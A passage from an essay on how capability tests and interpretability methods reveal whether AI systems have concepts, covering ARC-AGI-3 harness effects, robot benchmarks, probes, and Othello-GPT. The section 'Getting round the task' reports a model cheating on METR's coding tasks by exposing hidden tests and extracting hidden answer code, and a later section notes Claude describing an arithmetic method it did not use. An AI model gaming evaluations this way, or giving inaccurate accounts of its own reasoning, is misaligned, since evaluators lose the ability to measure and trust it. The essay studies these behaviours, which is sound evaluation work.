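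People also never saw the numbers. Someone given a grid of digits might notice that they were in order and use that, though Beger's team acknowledge that nobody has tested this. A simple transfer test for a model would be to change which number stands for which colour. The middle object would still be in the middle, but Claude's rule might pick out a different one. The team's preliminary experiments on related puzzles suggest that models have come to depend on the standard numbering, but they did not test newer models.

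### One model with two scores

Models have since been tested on harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. A model plays them through a harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

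With the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness used features designed by OpenAI to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. The games were the same, but changing the harness affected the score more than changing how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness, 34 points higher than its best score in the standard one.

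The 62.7 per cent score measures how well Astra plays when it also has to decide what to remember, which is a useful skill but a different one from working out a game's rules. A person playing under the standard condition would have a poor memory and a notepad. The human players, who between them could solve every game, had no notepad but could use their own memories. In that respect, the 99.9 per cent score is a fairer comparison with people, although it measures the model together with a memory system that OpenAI built for it.

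ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models, because every company's model then plays under the same conditions. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a poor idea, but some reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard one. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. Strands Agents, which makes software for running models, reports 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. Both companies have an interest in such results, but the large gap between harnesses fits ARC Prize's own figures for Astra.

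The high score is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of these games, because the games were designed to be unfamiliar. In OpenAI's harness, with reasoning at its maximum, it also used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of the levels. A model with a badly mistaken idea of the rules would probably waste moves. But nobody has checked whether the rules Astra inferred match the intended ones, as Beger's team did for ConceptARC, so it may sometimes have played efficiently with a rule that would fail in a slightly different game.

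With robots, it can be even harder to tell which part of the system a score measures. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Robotics*, had language models write code that could call a robot policy, find objects with separate vision programs, or move the gripper directly. Their recommended system raised success by up to 42.8 percentage points without retraining the policy. On familiar jobs, the code mostly called the policy. When objects had moved or the job had changed, the strongest coding model did better with code that measured the objects' positions and moved the gripper directly. In those cases the robot succeeded largely because it relied less on the policy, so its success isn't evidence that the policy had learned to find a moved bottle.

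### Getting round the task

A model can also do well by cheating. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

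GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests its final answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate depends on what one does with these attempts. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

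| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as success would be like crediting Clever Hans with arithmetic. The model showed considerable skill at finding answers that the testers had tried to hide, but not at the task itself. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which risks underestimating the model, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

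Harding and Sharadin's account of capability favours leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated, because they were not directed at solving the task in the intended way. But the model cheated on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and too little evidence remains without those attempts. An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

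A better approach would be to make cheating impossible and run the tasks again. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could state more clearly which methods are prohibited. If the model then solved the same tasks honestly, its tendency to cheat would have been hiding its ability. If it failed them, the lowest estimate would look about right.

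### Which changes are fair

People also do worse when a familiar task changes. A fluent typist types much more slowly on a keyboard whose letters have been rearranged, though she still knows the alphabet. If we don't take her slowness as a sign that she lacks that knowledge, we need a reason to conclude that a robot lacks the concept of a bottle when it misses one 14 centimetres from its usual place.

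One reason is that the typist's speed depends on where the keys are, but her knowledge of the letters does not. She can still find an "m" on a rearranged keyboard if she looks for it, so rearranging the keys is a fair test of her typing habits but not of whether she knows what an "m" is. Moving a bottle is a fairer test of whether a robot can recognise a bottle, provided the robot can see and reach it, because the bottle's position has nothing to do with what it is.

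Some of the changes to LIBERO fail this test. When Singh and Kanjilal moved objects 35 centimetres along one side of the table, half the trials were impossible because the object was beyond the arm's reach. In some others, the benchmark had moved the basket off the table. Without the impossible trials, RageVLA's score at 35 centimetres rises from 44.5 to 83 per cent, while π0.5 still scores zero. It is also unfair to give a robot the old instruction and mark it on the new job, since a person who followed the instruction would fail too.

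The result with the nonsense instruction is harder to interpret. Someone who has spent all morning putting salad dressing into a basket might assume "fdsgfdsgsd" is a typing error and do it again. Zhou's team treat the robot's behavior as a failure of understanding, but there is no right action to compare it with. A more informative test would put two familiar jobs in the same scene and change the instruction from one to the other. A robot that kept doing the first job would be failing to follow a clear instruction it had been trained to follow.

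Often the simplest way to find out whether a change is fair is to try it on people. LIBERO-PRO has no human comparison, though people would very likely still find a bottle that had changed places with another. For the letter puzzles with scrambled alphabets, Beger and colleagues cite studies in which changes that hurt language models' performance made no difference to people's. If people do just as well after a change, the new task cannot be impossible and is unlikely to be badly explained, but it can still impose an auxiliary demand on a machine.

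Fairness also depends on whether the subject is allowed to learn during the test. Padana had time to discover that a log would work. A robot policy in these tests usually cannot learn from a failed grasp, so it will reach for the old place on its fiftieth attempt as it did on its first. Testers could let each policy practice after the change and count how many attempts it needs. ARC-AGI-3 already does something similar by counting moves. A robot that recovered after two or three misses would share Padana's useful ability to adapt, even if its first attempt was no better than π0.5's.

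## What looking inside a system can add

When Singh and Kanjilal swapped the positions in RageVLA's list of objects and left the camera images alone, the robot usually failed. They could not have learned as much by moving a real bottle, because the list is inside the program. Povinelli's objection to behavioural tests is that a rule and a concept can lead to the same behaviour every time, but someone who can inspect the two mechanisms may still be able to tell them apart.

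### Reading a variable and changing it

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the square.

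A network's internal states may contain information that the network doesn't use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a story. A bird hears people call out their moves in the board game Othello and starts calling out moves itself, nearly always legal ones. Then someone finds that the bird has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board exactly. The bird seems to be using the seeds to choose its moves, but it might lay them out from habit and choose in some other way. Swapping one seed for the other kind would test this. If the bird's next call is legal on the board the seeds now show but illegal on the real one, the bird was using the seeds.

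Finding the seeds corresponds to probing, and swapping one corresponds to an intervention. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running and check whether its output changes accordingly. Almost any damage will change the output somehow, so the result is convincing only if the output changes in the way we would expect if the variable had really been different. A cruder intervention, called ablation, removes part of the activity, much as a stroke does, to see what the network can no longer do.

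Even as evidence that the information is present, a probe's score can mislead. A powerful probe may work out the answer for itself, and a network with random weights still passes on a good deal of its input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing the score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the whole input:

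share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's tests, a network had to combine the results of several studies, and a probe was used to read off the total weight the studies deserved. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the distance from floor to ceiling, the score went from 78 to 82 per cent, so the drop in the raw score doesn't by itself show that the network represented the total weight less well.

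### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained the main network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

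Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method from the network's weights and activations. The network treats each number as an angle. It turns *a* into the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It combines two numbers using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

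Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. With a single value of *k*, the closest wrong answers would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer that scores close to 1 for one value scores much lower for others.

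The probing evidence for this account is good, and the ablations make it hard to doubt. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies from its output, and improved slightly when they removed everything else.

The network's success on new sums had already shown that it wasn't just remembering answers. Looking inside showed which method it used and when that method developed. The trigonometric method was forming between roughly the 1,400th and 9,400th training passes, but the network still did poorly on new sums, so someone testing it only with sums would have seen no progress.

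Networks with the same skill can also differ inside. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same sums, and looks for something more abstract that the circuits share. But the trigonometric method appears in more than one design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a program that takes images of numbers and produces an image of the answer.

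Nanda's network has a skill that is general within its 113 numbers, but it is hard to credit the network with the concept of addition. It takes only two numbers as input, given as arbitrary labels, and can only output their sum. Evans and Camp would require it to use the idea of a sum in other thoughts, and we know enough about this network to say that it has no other thoughts.

### A board that the model never saw

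In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change squares several places away, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists from games of random legal moves. The training data included no board or rules, and each square was represented only by a symbol. The move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the model can't have relied on remembering whole games.

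They trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes misclassified, using whichever layer gave the lowest error.

| Network | Simple (linear) probe | More powerful probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

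If the powerful probe had been computing the state of the board on its own, it should have done well on the untrained network too.

Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the moves the model predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. On boards that could never occur in a legal game, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The model could not have learned what to do on those boards from its training games, so this is a transfer test done by changing the model's activations.

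The simple probe did badly because it tested whether each disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so the same black disc alternates between "mine" and "yours" from turn to turn. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" work very well, and adding the right numbers to the activations changes the model's moves as expected.

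Later checks mostly support the claim that the model represents the board internally. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board layout. Garg gives the simple probe a score of 0.99 and finds that it recovers 92 per cent of what simple features of the moves leave unexplained. Because the moves determine the board completely, the highest possible score should be 1, so those simple features alone must have scored above 0.8. This makes the 0.99 a little less impressive than it looks, but it still supports the claim.

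How the model works out the board is more controversial. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that it uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One is roughly "if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its mistakes. The model seems to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and neurons in just three of the eight layers detect three-quarters of them almost perfectly.

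The causal evidence is weaker for these neurons than for the board. Switching off one of the pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the relevant move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, perhaps because other neurons do the same job. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested and disproved one theory of how the model determines which discs to flip. The paper presents this as mild evidence against the idea that single neurons follow rules we can interpret, though it tested only a narrow set of rules.

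Othello-GPT could have both a bag of heuristics and a world model. It may use heuristics to compute the board state and to find the legal moves, but the interventions show that its moves depend on the board state it has computed. One reader of Lin's post also doubts that a tidier method is possible, because a model of this type can't feed its finished representation of one position into the same calculation for the next, the way a person updates the board after each move.

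A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of part of the world and guides prediction or action. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives a criterion for when a network has one. Roughly, we must be able to read the state of the world from the network's activations, the network's output must depend on that representation, and the representation must not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games has a representation of the board that meets all three conditions.

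The version trained on championship games probably does not. A powerful probe could read more than 90 per cent of the board's squares from its internal state. But *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes tests by Vafa's team in which this version accepted a move after one opening and rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

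A world model of the board is less than a concept of a board or a disc. Othello-GPT uses its board only to predict moves, and the version trained on random games doesn't need to represent winning. *MetaOthello* (2026) found slightly wider use in models trained on games with different rules. Probe directions for the board in ordinary Othello changed the model's moves in a variant about as well as the variant's own directions did. A representation used in two games is closer to what Evans had in mind than one used in a single game, though both games involve putting discs on the same 64 squares.

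Colin Allen would ask whether the model can detect its own mistakes. Cao and colleagues found that probes of the model's activations can distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify what is wrong with an illegal one, for example that the square is already occupied. So the model has information that could help it notice a mistake. They left for future research whether this information affects what the model does, and Allen's standard also requires learning from the mistake.

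### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They described its activations in terms of "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and traced which features affected which others. The method captures only part of the computation, so their account of Claude is less complete than Nanda's account of the small network.

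Claude adds 36 and 59 using two routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. The second route includes a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and favours answers ending in 5. If the first route places the sum between 88 and 97, the only candidate ending in 5 is 95.

When Claude is asked how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing the calculations.

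Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add, but Claude used a different one. This doesn't show that Claude lacks the concept of addition, since people are often wrong about how they do things. But it does show that asking a model how it reached an answer can mislead. A tester who had only Claude's answer and explanation would see nothing wrong, because the two are consistent.

Claude has a better claim to the concept than the clock network does. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In one example, a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, the model had to predict the year, 1995, and in effect added 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's predictions changed to match. So Claude uses the same piece of arithmetic in different contexts, which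 is some of the generality that a concept requires. A definition of adding that requires carrying would exclude Claude's two routes, but it would also exclude what most people do with an abacus.

Other models, like Claude, use rough estimates and look-ups to do arithmetic. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that several openly available models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. The individual patterns have little to do with addition as we understand it, but enough of them together give the right answer for most of the sums the models can do. A model that works this way should make more mistakes where its patterns overlap badly, whereas one that uses a general method should not. Researchers could therefore use what they find inside a model to predict its errors and then test the prediction.

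### Smallness in three languages

The best evidence of something like a concept in Claude concerns words. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including features for smallness and for opposites. Other features represented the language to answer in.

The researchers then changed these parts separately. Replacing "small" with "hot" made the model answer with a word for "cold". Replacing the request for an opposite with one for a synonym made it answer with another word for "small". They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning. This comes close to a direct test of Evans's generality constraint, because the researchers recombined the parts themselves.

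The experiment tested only a few combinations, and the researchers chose words with obvious opposites. A shared feature for smallness also doesn't show that Claude can tell which of two stones is smaller. Showing that would take a further experiment, in which changing the feature changed Claude's choice between objects in a picture as well as its choice of words.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it also represents a possible last word for the second line before it begins that line. Changing the features for that word changes the line leading up to it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* treats this as evidence of a limited form of planning. Camp requires that a thinker be able to use a concept when the thing it applies to is absent, and using the representation of a word before writing it is a small example.

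Some other claims about concepts in language models have held up less well. Garg rechecked four influential studies, including the Othello study, that had used probes to conclude that models represent geography, the state of the board, truth and the demographics of their users. The text alone largely explained some of these results. If a user mentions her husband and her pension, a probe can predict her age and sex even if the model has merely passed on those words. To tell whether the model has done anything more with them, we need to compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the text.

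### What neuroscientists can measure

Neuroscientists also use probes on animals, which they call decoding. In 2008 Maria Alessandra Umiltà's team recorded from neurons in monkeys that had learned to pick up food with two kinds of pliers. Ordinary pliers grip when the hand closes, but the other pair gripped when the hand opened. Many neurons in the areas that control movement were active when the pliers gripped the food, whichever way the hand was moving. Counting the pieces of food the monkeys picked up could not have shown that the activity of these neurons depends on what the tool achieves rather than on how the fingers move.

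That was a recording, so it doesn't show what the activity does. Researchers can test this in animals by changing the activity. In a famous 1990 experiment, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they passed a weak current through a small group of neurons that respond to motion in one direction, the monkeys became more likely to report that direction. As with the altered Othello boards, the judgement changed as the researchers had predicted.

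An experimenter can read every activation in Othello-GPT, change any of them exactly, and rerun the same game a thousand times. In a monkey, electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons, the current spreads to neighbouring cells, and the animal remembers the previous trial. Stroke damage is even cruder, as are magnetic pulses like those Seifert's team used on people choosing tools.

Recording from neurons and stimulating them could help answer Povinelli's question about weight. If the same neurons responded to the pull of a stone, the bending of a branch and the sinking of a cup, and stimulating them changed what the animal expected in each case, that would be good evidence that the animal connects the three. Researchers might try this with monkeys, but they are unlikely to get permission to try it with an orangutan.

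### Knowledge without a world model

In the philosopher L. A. Paul's 2026 taxonomy of knowledge, some kinds of knowledge do not require a world model. She attributes knowledge to simple animals that have no world model, and gives language models their own category.

Her view about animals fits the usual way of talking about task knowledge. A tick that clings to a passing mammal and feeds on it may have no internal representation of a mammal. If the tick's ability counts as a kind of knowledge, then finding a bag of heuristics inside a system shows which kind of knowledge it has, not that it has none. Padana might know how to open a nut in this sense even if she had no model of what happens when a log hits a shell.

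The separate category for language models is also reasonable. It is hard to place something that learned the rules of Othello from text, and can explain them, on a scale from ticks to people. Yildirim and Paul had earlier asked how far the "instrumental knowledge" they credit to such models might incorporate the structured world models that people have. Experiments like those with Othello are one way to find out, and the answer may differ by subject. However, we should still compare language models with people and animals. The feature for smallness, for example, is interesting because it does something we expect human concepts to do.

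### Knowing what to look for

Researchers can only find what they think to look for. Othello-GPT's representation of the board was hard to read until someone looked for "mine" and "yours". In a sudoku, each row, column and box must contain every digit once. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on these puzzles represents the state of such groups of cells. Anyone who expected one feature per cell, as in Othello, might have concluded that it had no world model.

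Networks also learn to multiply on a clock, but their activity looked like a jumble of every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from using a form of analysis suited to addition. Multiplication on a clock becomes addition if we write each number as a power of the same number and add the exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers analysed the network in these terms, they found a simple pattern much like the one for addition.

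Better tools can solve this sort of problem. But people can also agree about everything inside a system and disagree about whether it has a concept. We know almost exactly how the clock network adds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* would credit it with "principled" understanding, because it has replaced a list of memorised facts with a circuit that connects them, but Evans would not credit it with the concept of a sum. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) asks whether a system has an internal model of its subject, linked to that subject by stable "bridge principles", such as the convention that each symbol stands for one square. It finds such a model in Othello-GPT. Davidson thought that having any concept required a grasp of what it is to be mistaken, so finding the model with a better probe would not persuade him that Othello-GPT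 has concepts.

Anyone who could record every neuron in Padana's brain as she picked up the log would face the same choice about what to look for, and the recording would not settle it. On Allen's account, they should look for a signal that she had chosen a bad hammer, and for that signal's effect on her next choice. On Evans's, they should look for activity that stands for hammers and recurs when she thinks about other things she could do with one. On Bloom's, they would have to find some representation of what the maker of a tool intended.
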